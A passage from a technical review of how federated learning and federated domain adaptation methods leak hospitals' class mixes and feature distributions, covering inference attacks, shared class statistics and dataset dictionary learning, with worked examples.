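*Fed-Listing* also uses simulation, but with updates from the last layer. Its clients hold graphs, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and the network learns to sort the papers by topic. The gradients then depend on each paper's neighbours as well as its label, which makes the formula harder to invert. The server splits its auxiliary data among ten simulated clients, runs a full 50-round federation, and records every last-layer update. It repeats this with several kinds of class mix and trains a small network to predict the mix from the updates.

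The auxiliary data was either a fifth of the same dataset, which the clients did not use, or an artificial graph with random features. The total errors were:

| Dataset | Mixed classes, real auxiliary data | Mixed classes, artificial data | One class only, real auxiliary data | One class only, answering "equal shares" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora (7 classes) | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.29 | 1.71 |
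| PubMed (3) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Citeseer (6) | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Amazon Computers (10) | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.80 |

The attack was accurate on clients with mixed classes when it used real auxiliary data. Artificial data made the error two to three times as large, though still smaller than that of random guessing. The attack is therefore limited mainly by the quality of its auxiliary data, and good auxiliary data would be harder to get for a federation of hospitals with different scanners.

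The results in *Fed-Listing* don't support its conclusion that the attack does particularly well on clients with a single class or one dominant class. On Citeseer's single-class clients, the attack was no better than predicting equal shares for every class, and on PubMed's, its error was larger than that of random guessing. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a specialised clinic is likely to have one dominant class.

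The attack takes little compute, however. On Amazon Computers, the last layer has 4,800 of the model's nearly three million numbers, and training the attack model on them took 0.4 seconds, compared with about three minutes for all layers. A malicious server can also get much more accurate results. In the same experiments, EC-LDA, which shrinks the combined model's weights before sending it out, had a total error of at most 0.09 on any dataset and any mix. A client could notice this tampering, which also makes the trained model less accurate.

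A server can run such an attack for a legitimate reason, to catch free-riders, participants who send a slightly altered copy of the combined model instead of training. In *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024), the server infers a class mix from each client's update and checks whether it looks like the result of real training. *FRIDA* adapts two published attacks, which need the last layer's gradients, the previous round's model and the number of records the client used. Random noise is good enough as auxiliary data for this purpose, so a server with no data can run the check.

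### Predictions on public data are enough

In federated distillation, clients send only predictions, not models. The server picks samples from a public dataset, and each client runs its own model on them. The server then averages the predictions and returns the averages for the clients to imitate. The server never receives the last layer of a client's model, and clients can use different kinds of network.

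Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) showed in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* that the server can estimate a client's class mix without simulating clients or doing any training of its own. The server picks public samples spread evenly over the classes and averages the client's predicted probabilities over all of them. It uses this average as its estimate of the client's class mix, then averages the estimates from ten rounds.

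The method works because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to classes that were common in its training data. Shi and colleagues trained a network on photographs that included many cats and trucks. When they tested it on pictures of horses, its average probability was 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck".

Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans are healthy, and its model gives healthy public scans a 95% probability of being healthy and pneumonia scans 60%. The average over a public set with equal numbers of each is 77.5%. This underestimates the hospital's 90%, but it is far enough above 50% to correctly suggest that most of its scans are healthy. A perfect model would average 50% and reveal nothing about the hospital's mix. The attack therefore depends on the model's mistakes, and models trained on little data make many. In the experiments with ten clients, networks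 trained on one client's photographs alone were right less than half the time when the classes were unevenly spread.

Shi and colleagues found that the leak stayed about the same from round to round, even as the federation improved the models. They attribute this to each client training again on its private data just before it sends its predictions. More private training made the leak worse.

With class mixes spread as widely as in the main test by Ma and colleagues, the average error per class was 0.03 on ten classes of photographs, compared with 0.08 for random guesses. The total error was about 0.3. The estimate is much rougher than one from a full model, but the server needs only a single average to make it. Replacing the public data with photographs of different objects hardly changed the error. This suggests that the public samples need not resemble the client's data much, so a difference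 between scanners would not protect the client.

The finding also matters for black-box adaptation, whose developers present it as protecting the sources. If T can query hospital A's model, it can send a class-balanced set of public scans and average the predictions to estimate A's class mix. A's interface would leak less if it returned only a class name, but T could still detect a bias towards "healthy" from how often the model predicted it.

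Shi and colleagues also used the predictions to test whether a particular image was in a client's training set. At best, they identified 36% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The predictions revealed less about which images were in the training set when a client had very uneven classes, but the server could still estimate that client's class mix.

### Properties that the labels do not record

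All of these attacks infer the mix of classes that the model learns to predict. Property inference targets other facts about the dataset, such as the share of women among the patients. Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021), in *Towards Causal Federated Learning for Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*, take the idea for collaborative training from a 2019 paper on unintended feature leakage by Melis, Song, De Cristofaro and Shmatikov. A client computes its update in each round from batches of its own data, so the update can contain information about properties unrelated to the task. An attacker needs example data labelled with the property. It typically trains models on datasets with and without the property, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart.

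Francis and colleagues chose the client's domain, meaning the kind of data it held, as the property to infer. In one experiment, each client had handwritten digits rotated by a different angle (0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees). For hospitals, the equivalent would be the make of scanner or the type of patient. The attacker would need scans labelled with those details, which a server run by a hospital or a scanner manufacturer could well have.

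One study compared ordinary federated training with a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same on every client. A model that ignores rotation when it recognises digits, for example, should carry less information about rotation. In the study, models trained this way were better protected against property inference, but the published accuracies do not separate this attack from tests of whether a record was in the training set, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

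Their method has a larger problem. Each client sends the server the feature vectors and labels of its data, so the server can learn the client's class mix by counting the labels. Features that are the same across domains may hide which scanner a client used, but they don't hide the class mix. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that sending features raises privacy concerns, and propose a variant in which clients send weights instead and the server gives every client a small shared dataset.

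### What KD3A's leakage test measured

Feng and colleagues ran a gradient leakage attack that recovered images from FADA but not from KD3A. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and a guessed label, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both step by step until that gradient matches the one the client sent. If the client computed its gradient from one image, or a few, the result can look very much like the original.

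Feng and colleagues showed the difference in pictures but did not measure how closely the recovered images matched the originals. The result is plausible because hospital A's upload in KD3A combines a full pass of 120 batches, and no single scan has much influence on the total.

Combining many scans does, however, make A's class mix easier to infer. An average over 6,000 scans gives a more reliable estimate than an average over 50, although predictions drift during a long pass, which removes some of the advantage. The attacks in *FRIDA* require A's uploaded last layer, the model that A started from and the number of A's records, and KD3A gives T all three. T could also use its own scans as auxiliary data, with labels from the knowledge vote.

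Feng and colleagues did not test for this. The distribution inference game would be a suitable test, with T guessing from A's upload whether A had an even mix or 30% pneumonia. Passing the image test does not show how A would do in this game.

### Which attacks fail in realistic training

The image result has independent support. Zhu and colleagues ran nine image-reconstruction attacks, eight by a server and one by a client, in simulated federations of 10 to 1,000 clients. The attacker received what a real server gets, the change in a model after one or more passes through a client's data, whereas earlier experiments had often provided a gradient from a single batch.

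With about 500 images per client and batches of 10, the original gradient leakage attack produced unrecognisable pictures. The best attack that left the training procedure unchanged produced a few vaguely recognisable ones, but it produced only blocks of colour when each client had about 5,000 images, when batches grew to 50, or when clients made five passes over their data instead of one. An attack using an image generator produced clear pictures, but they came mostly from the generator's earlier training.

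Two attacks did better by changing the model. One inserted an extra block in front of the network and recovered good images, but a model with that block failed to learn its task. The other added an output class and recovered handwritten digits, but not colour photographs. An unmodified system was vulnerable only in an extreme case, with about 50 images per client and a simple network. Hospitals with thousands of scans each are far from that case, so an honest-but-curious server using these methods is unlikely to recover their images.

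Zhu and colleagues' findings about labels are more limited. In their review of earlier work, they write that label inference had not worked well with several local passes and batches larger than about 50. In their own experiments, DLF's label-counting step needed a very small learning rate and failed to run with 10 clients. They attribute many of the poor reconstructions to wrong label counts. But they did not measure how far the estimated class mix was from the true one, because they estimated labels only to reconstruct images.

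The attacks of 2025 and 2026 also avoid much of this difficulty because they don't have to work backwards through the training steps. Ma and colleagues tested theirs on clients with thousands of images, and Shi and colleagues had clients make twenty passes over their data in the first round and five in each later round.

Rebuilding images also requires more accurate label counts than estimating case mix, because each image needs the right label. If B has 900 cases of bacterial pneumonia and the attacker counts 810, 90 of its reconstructions start from the wrong label. For a rival hospital that wants to know B's case mix, the same mistake gives 27% instead of 30%, which is close enough.

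## What do class averages, covariances and mixture models reveal?

A server that receives model updates has to infer a client's class mix from them. In several newer methods, clients describe their data directly. All clients use the same encoder, pretrained on a large public collection of images, and in most of these methods they leave it unchanged. Each client runs its data through the encoder once and sends the server a summary of the feature vectors in each class. The server then uses these summaries to build a classifier on top of the encoder.

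Clients can share these summaries in one round, whereas FedAvg usually needs many. Several of the summaries are sums, so their total is the same no matter how the records are divided among the clients. Large differences between clients therefore do much less harm than in FedAvg.

### What each method sends

Let f(x) be the feature vector of scan x. For each class c, a client can compute:

- n_c, the number of its scans in the class
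- A_c = Σ f(x), the sum of their feature vectors
- m_c = A_c / n_c, the class average, or prototype
- S_c = Σ f(x) f(x)ᵀ, the second-moment matrix

The entry of S_c in row i and column j is the product of features i and j, summed over the examples in the class. S_c, the count and the average together give the covariance matrix, which contains each feature's variance and how much each pair of features varies together. The client's matrix B is the sum of S_c over all classes.

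| Method | What a client sends |
| --- | --- |
| MPFT | for each class, m_c, or several cluster centres, or some of the actual feature vectors |
| FedCOF | n_c and m_c |
| FedCGS | n_c, A_c and the single matrix B |
| GH-OFL | n_c and A_c, plus B, every S_c, or only the diagonals of the S_c |
| CCVR | n_c, m_c and a covariance matrix for each class |
| FedPFT | for each class, n_c and a Gaussian mixture |

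Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) developed MPFT in *Enhancing Federated Domain Adaptation with Multi-Domain Prototype-Based Federated Fine-Tuning*. They use "federated domain adaptation" to mean a setting where every client has labels and the model must work on all the clients' domains. In MPFT, the server trains a small add-on network on the prototypes from all clients and sends it back to them.

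FedCGS (Guan, Zhou and Gu, 2025, *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning*) needs no training, because the server computes the classifier from the totals with a formula. *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (Turazza, Picone and Mamei, 2026) extends FedCGS with several such formulas, each using different statistics. FedCOF (Goswami, Magistri and colleagues, 2024, *Covariances for Free*) needs only averages and counts.

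CCVR, from *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021), is the only one of these methods that changes the encoder. The clients first train a whole model with an ordinary federated method. Luo and colleagues found that the clients' models differed most in the last layer, so the server retrains only that layer, using artificial feature vectors drawn from bell curves. FedPFT, from *Parametric Feature Transfer* (Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues, 2024), fits a mixture of bell curves, often ten or more, to each class, so it can follow irregularly shaped feature distributions.

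### Why a summary is an estimate of the distribution

Suppose hospital C has 900 healthy scans and 100 with pneumonia, and consider a single feature. It averages 1.0 on the healthy scans and 3.0 on the others, with a variance of 0.25 in both classes. Under FedCGS, C uploads the counts 900 and 100, the sums 900 and 300, and the sum of squares over all its scans:

900 × (1.0² + 0.25) + 100 × (3.0² + 0.25) = 2,050

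The server divides the sums by the counts and gets the averages back. The variance within the classes follows from the same numbers:

(2,050 − 900 × 1.0² − 100 × 3.0²) / (1,000 − 2) = 0.25

The server can now write down an estimate of C's distribution. For a feature value z and a class c, it is

(n_c / n) · N(z; m_c, Σ)

where n is the total number of scans and N is the bell curve with average m_c and covariance Σ. Here that means 90% of cases on a curve around 1.0 and 10% on a curve around 3.0. The counts, averages and covariance are all the parameters that this estimate has, so the upload and the estimate contain the same information. (The variance formula is the one Turazza and colleagues use. Guan and colleagues measure the spread around the overall average, which gives 0.61, but a server with these numbers can compute either.)

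FedPFT estimates each class's features with a mixture instead of a single curve. The server draws as many artificial feature vectors from each class's mixture as the client had real ones, labels them and trains the classifier on them. In one test, a client with photographs sent its mixtures to a client with sketches. The resulting classifier scored 89.12% on both kinds of image, compared with 89.15% when the second client had the real features.

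Beitollahi and colleagues also prove a bound on how often such a classifier errs on a client's real data. If it makes no mistakes on the artificial vectors, its error rate on the real data is at most √(D/2). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the client's feature distribution and the mixture, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. With D = 0.02, the error rate is at most 10%. Tightening the bound requires a mixture closer to the client's distribution, which also makes the upload more useful to a rival.

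The server can also use samples from C's mixtures to estimate what share of C's scans come from women. Everyone has the encoder, so a server that owns some scans labelled by the patient's sex can turn them into feature vectors and train a classifier to separate women from men. It can then draw 1,000 artificial vectors from C's mixtures and count how many the classifier labels as female. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how visible sex is in the features and how different the scanners are, but the server needs neither C's model nor any simulated clients. Goswami and colleagues similarly warn that covariances could "expose the feature distribution of clients to the server" because all clients share one encoder.

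Turazza and colleagues found that bell curves fit image features poorly. On three image datasets, the average skewness of a feature within a class was between 1.7 and 2.4, while a bell curve has a skewness of 0. Using one bell curve per class therefore gets the shape of the distribution wrong, but the class proportions, averages and covariances are still exact because they are computed directly from the data.

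They nevertheless argue that such summaries leak little, because infinitely many datasets have the same counts, sums and second moments. This ambiguity does protect individual scans, but it doesn't hide a hospital's class mix, averages or covariances, which are the same in all of those datasets.

Turazza and colleagues also claim that a client's summary leaks no more than its FedAvg uploads would, by any measure under which processing a message cannot add information. This would follow if the summary could be computed from the uploaded models, but in general it can't. The claim looks wrong for the class mix, because the class counts give the mix exactly, while attacks on model updates only estimate it. GH-OFL can also compress the features with a public random matrix, but this doesn't change the counts.

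All of this assumes the server receives C's summary separately. FedCGS and GH-OFL use only totals over all clients, so encrypted summation could hide each client's summary.

### Covariances that nobody sent

FedCOF clients keep their covariances to themselves, and the server estimates them from the class averages. The average of n independent scans has the variance of a single scan divided by n. If healthy scans have a variance of 0.25 and a hospital has 100 of them, its average typically misses the true one by 0.05. The square of the miss times 100 brings back the 0.25. For K clients, the formula is

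Σ_c ≈ 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ n(k,c) · (m(k,c) − m_c)(m(k,c) − m_c)ᵀ

where m(k,c) is client k's average for class c and m_c is the average over all clients.

The formula assumes that scans of one class follow the same distribution everywhere. If they do, the result is as accurate for C's healthy scans as for anyone else's, so the server has a complete bell curve for each of C's classes even though C never sent a covariance.

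If the scanners differ, the formula gives a badly wrong estimate. For example, if three hospitals each have 1,000 healthy scans with a variance of 0.25, and the scanners shift their averages to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the shifts alone add ½ × 1,000 × (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 40 to the estimated variance. FedCOF therefore keeps a client's covariance private mainly when its estimate of that covariance is poor.

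Goswami and colleagues measured the damage on six clients, each with a different kind of picture, such as clip art, sketches or photographs. FedCOF reached 74.1%, and a method that uses only class averages reached 65.8%. Fed3R, an earlier method whose clients send the class sums and the matrix B, reached 81.9%.

Accuracy rose to 78.8% when each client sent ten averages per class, each computed over a different random part of its images. But the server can apply the formula to one client's ten averages, which all come from the same scanner, and get a rough estimate of that client's covariance, which FedCOF was supposed to keep private.

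### What the privacy tests measured

The developers tested whether an attacker can rebuild an image. Beitollahi and colleagues describe their test in the most detail. The attacker was another client with 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and the victim had 10,000 others. The attacker ran its own photographs through the encoder and trained an image generator to turn the feature vectors back into pictures. It then applied the generator to whatever the victim had shared.

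Beitollahi and colleagues first removed the 1,000 victim images that most resembled one of the attacker's. They scored reconstructions of the rest with SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, a neural-network distance that is lower for more similar images. The scores cover only the best 1%, or 90 images, which they picked by comparing the reconstructions with the originals.

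| What the attacker used | SSIM | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw feature vectors | 0.535 | 0.257 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.508 | 0.423 |
| Gaussian mixtures with noise for differential privacy | 0.483 | 0.511 |
| Its own most similar photographs, with no reconstruction | 0.500 | 0.389 |

Compared with the baseline in the last row, the mixtures improved SSIM by 0.008 but did worse in LPIPS, so they gave the attacker practically no help. Raw features did help, and they helped more with a different encoder, where the SSIM was 0.674.

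This is good evidence that mixtures protect images when classes are large (about 1,000 images each here), but it doesn't extend to small classes. If a hospital fits ten bell curves to ten cases of a disease, each curve can end up fitting a single case, and its average is then that patient's feature vector.

Guan and colleagues tested a client with only four pictures of aquarium fish. Inverting the individual feature vectors produced clear pictures, while inverting the FedCGS upload produced poor ones. They conclude that the upload cannot be used to recover the original data, but one attack on one small client is not enough evidence for that.

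The algebra also suggests otherwise. Four feature vectors of 512 numbers, the size used in the main experiments, contain 2,048 unknowns. The sum and the matrix B together fix all of them except for a rotation with three free angles. With two pictures, they fix the features completely. For example, if the two values of a single feature add up to 6 and their squares add up to 26, the values must be 1 and 5. The same calculation works for whole vectors and gives the attacker raw features, the one input that helped in the CIFAR-10 test.

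Turazza and colleagues warn that second moments can leak information when a class has few records, especially if clients send a matrix for every class. They recommend dropping or merging such classes, which is important for a hospital with, for example, two cases of a rare disease.

Sharing class averages without covariance matrices is safer, because many different sets of vectors have the same average. Goswami and colleagues, citing Luo and colleagues, say that inversion attacks do not easily rebuild exact images from these averages.

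Zhang and colleagues tested MPFT with a feature-space hijacking attack, which tried to rebuild images from the uploaded prototypes. They report that the attack failed even after long training and when the attacker knew the encoder. This is a little surprising because one of MPFT's options is to upload a random selection of real feature vectors. The two studies used different encoders and attacks, and MPFT can add noise to its prototypes, so both results may well be right. I would not rely on the hijacking result for the option that uploads real vectors without noise.

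A server that receives C's counts needs no attack to learn C's class mix. In the distribution inference game, it can tell a 10% share of pneumonia from a 30% share every time.

### Hiding the class counts

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the counts can leak label information. They suggest encrypting the summation of everything a client uploads or, to save communication, only of the counts. Encrypting only the counts doesn't hide much, because the server still receives C's class sums unencrypted, 900 and 300 in the example. The server also has the average of each class over all the hospitals. If these averages are 1.0 and 3.0, dividing the sums by them gives counts of 900 and 100. A different scanner would make the result less exact, but an error of a few percent would hardly matter to a competitor.

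MPFT has a similar problem even though its clients send no counts. When clients send cluster centres or real vectors, the number they send for each class is a fixed fraction of the class size. At a rate of 10%, C would send 90 prototypes for healthy and 10 for pneumonia. Only the option of sending one average per class avoids this.

Goswami and colleagues added random noise to the counts, and FedCOF's accuracy fell only slightly. How much the noise hides depends on its size relative to the counts. In their experiment, a client had on average about 17 images of each class it held. The strongest noise came from a Laplace distribution, which is bell-like with heavier tails, and had a scale of 10, so it could obscure these counts considerably. The same noise added to hospital A's count of 3,000 pneumonia scans would change pneumonia's share by a fraction of a percentage point.

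They also tried noise proportional to the count, up to 90% of it in either direction, which would hide A's share much better. They show one client's noisy counts next to the true ones, but they don't measure how closely a server could still estimate the mix. Proportional noise also leaves a count of zero at zero, and a hospital has no average to send for a disease it has never seen, so the server can still see which diseases a hospital treats.

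### What a client can leave out

A server needs class counts to correct for label shift. In the example, if both classes are equally common, the best cut-off between healthy and pneumonia is 2.0, halfway between the averages. If 90% of patients are healthy, it moves to 2.27. Without counts, the server has to treat the classes as equally common.

But T can make the correction itself. In FedCGS, the server uses the class shares only by adding the logarithm of each share to that class's score. The server could omit this term and let T add its own, using shares that T estimates locally. The sources' counts would then be needed only to give larger hospitals more weight in the class averages. FedCOF is less flexible because its covariance formula also needs the counts.

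Covariances matter for covariate shift. If T's new scanner only moves the averages, the averages are enough to correct for it. If it also makes pneumonia scans more variable, for example with a variance of 1.0 compared with 0.25 for healthy scans, the cut-off for equally common classes moves from 2.0 to 1.83, a change that can't be calculated from the averages alone.

Turazza and colleagues compared a classifier that uses one covariance matrix for all classes with one that uses a matrix per class. On clean images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classifiers scored 63.9% and 66.5% respectively. On versions of the images with heavy noise, blur and similar damage, they scored 37.6% and 64.3%. The per-class matrices are the most helpful statistic under a large shift, but also the riskiest to send, because they expose small classes.

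T cannot compute class summaries because it has no labels. It could send the average and covariance of all its scans, which is enough to align its features with the sources'. But the overall average would reveal T's class mix, just as the BatchNorm averages do in KD3A. T can avoid this by asking for the sources' summaries and aligning the features on its own machines. T then sends no summaries of its own, but A, B and C disclose their distributions to T, which is another hospital.

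## How does dataset dictionary learning split a distribution into a shared and a private part?

A hospital that uploads a Gaussian mixture for each class gives the server a full description of its data. Dataset dictionary learning (DaDiL) splits that description into a few artificial labelled datasets, called atoms, which all the hospitals share, and a short list of weights for each hospital, called its barycentric coordinates. Each hospital uses its weights to combine the atoms and reproduce its own data. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation through Dataset Dictionary Learning in Wasserstein Space* (Fernandes Montesuma, Ngolè Mboula and Souloumiac, 2023) developed the method for data stored in one place. In the federated version, FedDaDiL, the hospitals exchange the atoms with the server, but each hospital keeps its coordinates to itself.

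### How to average two datasets

DaDiL combines datasets using optimal transport, which compares distributions by finding the lowest-cost way to move mass from one to the other (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*).

Take two tiny datasets on a line, one with the points 1 and 3 and one with the points 5 and 9. Each point carries half of its dataset's mass, and moving a unit of mass costs the square of the distance. There are two ways to move the first dataset onto the second without splitting a point:

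- 1 → 5 and 3 → 9 costs ½ · 4² + ½ · 6² = 26
- 1 → 9 and 3 → 5 costs ½ · 8² + ½ · 2² = 34

Splitting the points gives a cost between these two, so 26 is the lowest possible. The list of how much mass goes from each point to each other point is the transport plan. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, is the square root of the lowest cost, here about 5.1. (The simplest Wasserstein distance averages the distances themselves, but squaring them makes averages of datasets easier to calculate.)

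The Wasserstein barycenter of two datasets P₁ and P₂, with weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to one, is the distribution B that minimises

α₁ · W₂(P₁, B)² + α₂ · W₂(P₂, B)²

On a line, we can find the barycenter by sorting the points of each dataset and averaging those with the same rank. *Distributional Matrix Completion via Nearest Neighbors in the Wasserstein Space* (2024) also uses this method. With equal weights, the barycenter of the two datasets consists of the points 3 and 6. With weights of ¼ and ¾, it consists of 4 and 7.5.

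Pooling the datasets instead gives the four points 1, 3, 5 and 9. If the points are values of a chest-scan feature and each dataset comes from a different make of scanner, pooling produces a mixture of scans from both makes. The barycenter shows what a scanner halfway between them might produce. This is useful for domain adaptation because T's scanner may resemble neither of the others, and pooling or reweighting can only return scans that some hospital already has.

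Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers and cannot be sorted, so finding the optimal transport plan requires solving a linear program. The time this takes grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of points, so DaDiL works on small random batches. To find a barycenter, it starts from random points, computes the optimal plan from them to each dataset, moves every point to the weighted average of the places its mass would go, and repeats. The plans are fairly simple. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) includes a proof that some optimal plan between n points and m points needs at most n + m − 1 separate moves.

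### Datasets as averages of shared atoms

Suppose there are two atoms. Atom 1 has a healthy scan at 1 and a pneumonia scan at 3, and atom 2 has a healthy scan at 5 and a pneumonia scan at 9. Three hospitals with two scans each can then have these coordinates:

| Hospital | Its scans | Weight on atom 1 | Weight on atom 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 (healthy), 4.5 (pneumonia) | ¾ | ¼ |
| T | 3, 6 (no labels) | ½ | ½ |
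| B | 4 (healthy), 7.5 (pneumonia) | ¼ | ¾ |

Each hospital's scans are the barycenter of the atoms with its own weights. The atoms and weights are not known in advance, so DaDiL learns both by minimising

(1/N) · Σₗ loss( Qₗ , B(αₗ ; P) )

Here N is the number of clients, Qₗ is the data of client l, P is the set of K atoms, and B(αₗ ; P) is their barycenter with the weights αₗ. For T, the loss compares only features. For a client with labels, the cost of moving one scan onto another also depends on the diagnosis:

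cost = ‖x − x′‖² + β · ‖y − y′‖²

The label y is a list of class probabilities, so (1, 0) means healthy and (0, 1) means pneumonia. Matching a healthy scan with a pneumonia scan adds a penalty of 2β, so a large β makes such matches rare. The barycenter averages the labels of matched points along with their features, so one of its points can be labeled 70% healthy.

The atoms start as random noise, and learning can move their points anywhere. A simpler design would use the source datasets as atoms and learn only the weights. In 2023, Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues tried this on Caltech-Office, a benchmark with photographs of ten kinds of object from four domains. The simpler design reached 86% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 95% for learned atoms. They conclude that the target was not in the Wasserstein hull of the sources, which is the set of all barycenters that the sources can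 form.

With learned atoms, A, B and C also don't have to share their own feature vectors in a federation. However, the objective doesn't prevent an atom's point from ending up close to one patient's features.

### What happens in a round of FedDaDiL

*Federated Dataset Dictionary Learning for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Espinoza Castellon, Mayoue and colleagues, 2023) introduced the federated version, and Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues revised it in 2024. In both versions, the clients need to use the same encoder to turn their scans into features.

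In 2024, the source clients trained this encoder with FedAvg. They started from a network pretrained on public images, made 12 passes through their data and uploaded their models after each pass. The encoder then stayed fixed.

This first stage can expose the sources' distributions. The server receives 12 complete models from each source, including their last layers and BatchNorm averages, so it can use the attacks on model updates to estimate each source's class mix. T is safe from these attacks because it takes no part in this stage. Espinoza Castellon and colleagues' 2023 image experiment used features from an existing network, which avoids the problem if that network was trained on public data.

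The dictionary stage works as follows:

1. The server creates K atoms with n labelled points each, and every client chooses starting coordinates.
2. The server sends the atoms to the clients, including T.
3. Each client draws a batch of its own scans and a batch of points from every atom. It computes the barycenter of the atom points with its own coordinates and measures how far this is from its scans.
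4. It changes the atom points and its coordinates slightly to reduce that distance. If the new coordinates are negative or don't add up to one, it replaces them with the nearest valid ones. For example, 0.70 and 0.40 become 0.65 and 0.35.
5. After one or more passes, it returns its version of the atoms and keeps its coordinates.
6. The server combines the versions into one set of atoms for the next round.

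Suppose T starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Its barycenter then has points at 1.8 and 4.2, while its scans are at 3 and 6, so the loss is ½ · 1.2² + ½ · 1.8² = 2.34. Moving weight to atom 2 reduces the loss, which reaches zero when both weights are ½. Moving the atoms' points upwards also reduces the loss, and FedDaDiL does both at once. T's loss doesn't involve labels, so its steps leave the atoms' labels unchanged, and only steps by A, B and C update which of the atoms' points are labelled pneumonia.

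Atoms can be much smaller than the data they describe. Office-Home, a benchmark of 15,500 images in four styles, needed three atoms of 1,950 points each.

### Two ways to combine the clients' atoms

In the 2023 method, the server sent each participating client only a batch of points from every atom. After training, it kept one randomly chosen client's version and discarded the others. Espinoza Castellon and colleagues considered averaging "not feasible" because source clients minimise a loss that uses labels and the target minimises one that does not. The random choice imitates DaDiL, which uses a different batch of atom points for each domain.

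This wastes most of the work in a round, but the loss over all clients still fell. Espinoza Castellon and colleagues infer that the atoms one client improves also suit the others. The clients' versions of the atoms differed more when clients trained longer between rounds, but they grew more alike as training went on. The final loss was higher than when DaDiL trained on all the data in one place.

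In the 2024 paper, the server instead takes the plain average of the features and labels that the N clients return for each point of each atom. If the four hospitals return a point at 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4, its new position is 1.1. Averaging point by point makes sense because all clients start the round from the same copy, so the tenth point of atom 2 is the same point at every hospital.

Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues support this rule with an experiment and a theorem. In the experiment, they blended two clients' versions in different proportions and found that averaging lowered the loss. The theorem shows that if every atom point moves by the same vector, the loss is a quadratic function of the move. Clients don't move points this way, so the theorem covers only a small part of what happens, and the experiment is the better evidence.

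Under the 2023 rule, a client receives another client's atom points unmixed, without knowing whose they are, while under the 2024 rule it receives a blend of every client's points. The server receives each client's version under both rules.

### How the target client gets a classifier

At the end, T has the final atoms, its own coordinates and its unlabelled scans. It can train a classifier on its own machines by reconstruction (R) or ensembling (E).

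For R, T computes the barycenter of the atoms with its own coordinates. Each point i of the barycenter has features z(i) and a label y(i):

z(i) = n · Σₖ αₖ · Σⱼ πₖ(i, j) · zₖ(j)

y(i) = n · Σₖ αₖ · Σⱼ πₖ(i, j) · yₖ(j)

Here αₖ is T's weight on atom k, zₖ(j) and yₖ(j) are the features and label of that atom's point j, and πₖ(i, j) is the mass that the cheapest plan moves between the two points. Every point of the barycenter carries a mass of 1/n, so the factor n turns the masses into proportions. T then trains a classifier h on these labelled points by minimising

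(1/n) · Σᵢ loss( h(z(i)), y(i) )

In the example, T obtains a healthy point at 3 and a pneumonia point at 6. These are its own two scans, now labeled, and a classifier trained on them puts the cut-off at 4.5.

For E, T trains a separate classifier hₖ on each atom and averages their predictions for a scan z:

h(z) = Σₖ αₖ · hₖ(z)

The cut-offs are 2 for atom 1 and 7 for atom 2. Suppose each classifier's probability of pneumonia follows a standard logistic curve centred on its cut-off. For T's scan at 3, the two classifiers give 73% and 2%, an average of 37%. For the scan at 6, they give 98% and 27%, an average of 63%. R would give 18% and 82%, so E gives the same diagnoses as R but with less confidence.

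Fernandes Montesuma, Ngolè Mboula and Souloumiac give an upper bound on T's error for each approach. For R it is

error on T ≤ error on the rebuilt data + W₂(T's data, rebuilt data) + ζ + λ

The term ζ shrinks as the datasets grow, and λ is again the total error of the best joint classifier. Dictionary learning reduces the W₂ term directly. The bound for E has an additional term, Σₖ αₖ · W₂(Pₖ, B), which is large when the atoms are far from the rebuilt data, as in the example. However, in the 2024 experiments on five image benchmarks, the average accuracies of R and E were within half a percentage point of each other.

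T has no labels, so it can't check whether λ is right. If both of its scans, at 3 and 6, were healthy, the coordinates ½ and ½ would still fit perfectly, and R would wrongly label the scan at 6 as pneumonia. The method assumes that scans with similar features have the same diagnosis at T as in the rebuilt data.

### What the coordinates describe

In the formulas for R, averaging y(i) over all points gives the average of the atoms' class mixes, weighted by the client's coordinates. If 0% of atom 1 and 50% of atom 2 is pneumonia, a hospital with coordinates of 0.8 and 0.2 has a rebuilt dataset with 10% pneumonia. The average of every feature follows the same rule. The coordinates can therefore encode case mix as well as scanner type.

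The coordinates encode case mix only if the atoms differ in it. In the 2023 experiments, Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues drew source batches with equal numbers from each class. Atoms learned from such batches should all have nearly equal class proportions, so T's rebuilt data would too, whatever its weights. The coordinates would then mostly describe what the images look like.

An experiment with a later version of the method supports the same conclusion. In *DeFed-GMM-DaDiL*, Clain, Fernandes Montesuma and Ngolè Mboula (2026) fixed three atoms learned from the source clients of Office-Home and fitted the target's coordinates to them. With all 65 classes in the target's data, the coordinates were 0, 0.48 and 0.52. After they removed 30 of the classes, no coordinate changed by more than 0.05, and the rebuilt data still contained the missing classes. This is useful for a hospital that wants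 to recognise a rare disease it hasn't yet seen. It also means that these coordinates reveal little about which classes the target had.

### The authors' privacy argument

In the DaDiL objective, a client's coordinates appear only in that client's term of the sum, so each client can adjust them using its own data, and neither the server nor another client needs them. Espinoza Castellon and colleagues call the dictionary's atoms and coordinates decoupled, and conclude that keeping the coordinates local reinforces the clients' privacy. In 2024, Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues described each client's distribution as a barycenter of "public atoms, weighted by private barycentric coordinates".

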